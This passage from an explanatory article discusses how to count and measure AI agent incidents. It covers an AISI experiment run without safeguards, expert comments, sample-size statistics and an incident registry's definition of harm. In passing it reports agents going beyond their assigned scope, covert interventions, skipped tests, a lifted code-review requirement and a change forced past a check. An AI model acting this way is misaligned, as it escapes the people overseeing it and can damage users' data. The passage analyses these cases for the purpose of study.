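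Outside experts disagreed about how to describe the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the behavior possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the experiment good science but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly that "you just don't test without monitoring."

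Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not the risk added by removing the safeguards. Estimating that would also require runs with the safeguards in place, and AISI had none. It was comparing an old simulated network with a new one. Nuclear inspectors can estimate the risk added by a failed generator because their model also gives the risk with a working one.

Even a comparison with all the safeguards restored wouldn't show which one mattered. Without internet access, the agents couldn't have reached anyone outside. The filters might have prevented some actions, and live monitoring might have stopped others partway. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which made the agent wrongly believe it had to go beyond the intended scope, although some agents did so even with correct instructions. Separating these effects would take several groups of runs. If the filters alone reduced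 the rate from 8% to 2%, for instance, researchers would need about 200 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What a count of realized harm would leave out

*Agent Incident*, a registry run by the security company Enkrypt AI, records separately whether a safeguard held and whether real harm followed. It counts harm only if a real party suffered real consequences because of an AI agent. That definition excludes all the simulated cases, including Gemini's 11 covert interventions, and very likely AISI's 19 actions too. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

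A count of harmful cases would also exclude both of Transluce's examples. It would exclude the skipped tests because a reviewer could still have caught any fault, and the lifted review requirement unless the unreviewed code later hurt someone, which the transcript doesn't show. METR's two scores don't measure harm, so we can't tell from them how many of its 44 incidents would be included. The count would include a case where an agent forced a change past a check and destroyed or leaked someone's data, but exclude one where an agent forced through the same kind of change and happened to do no damage.
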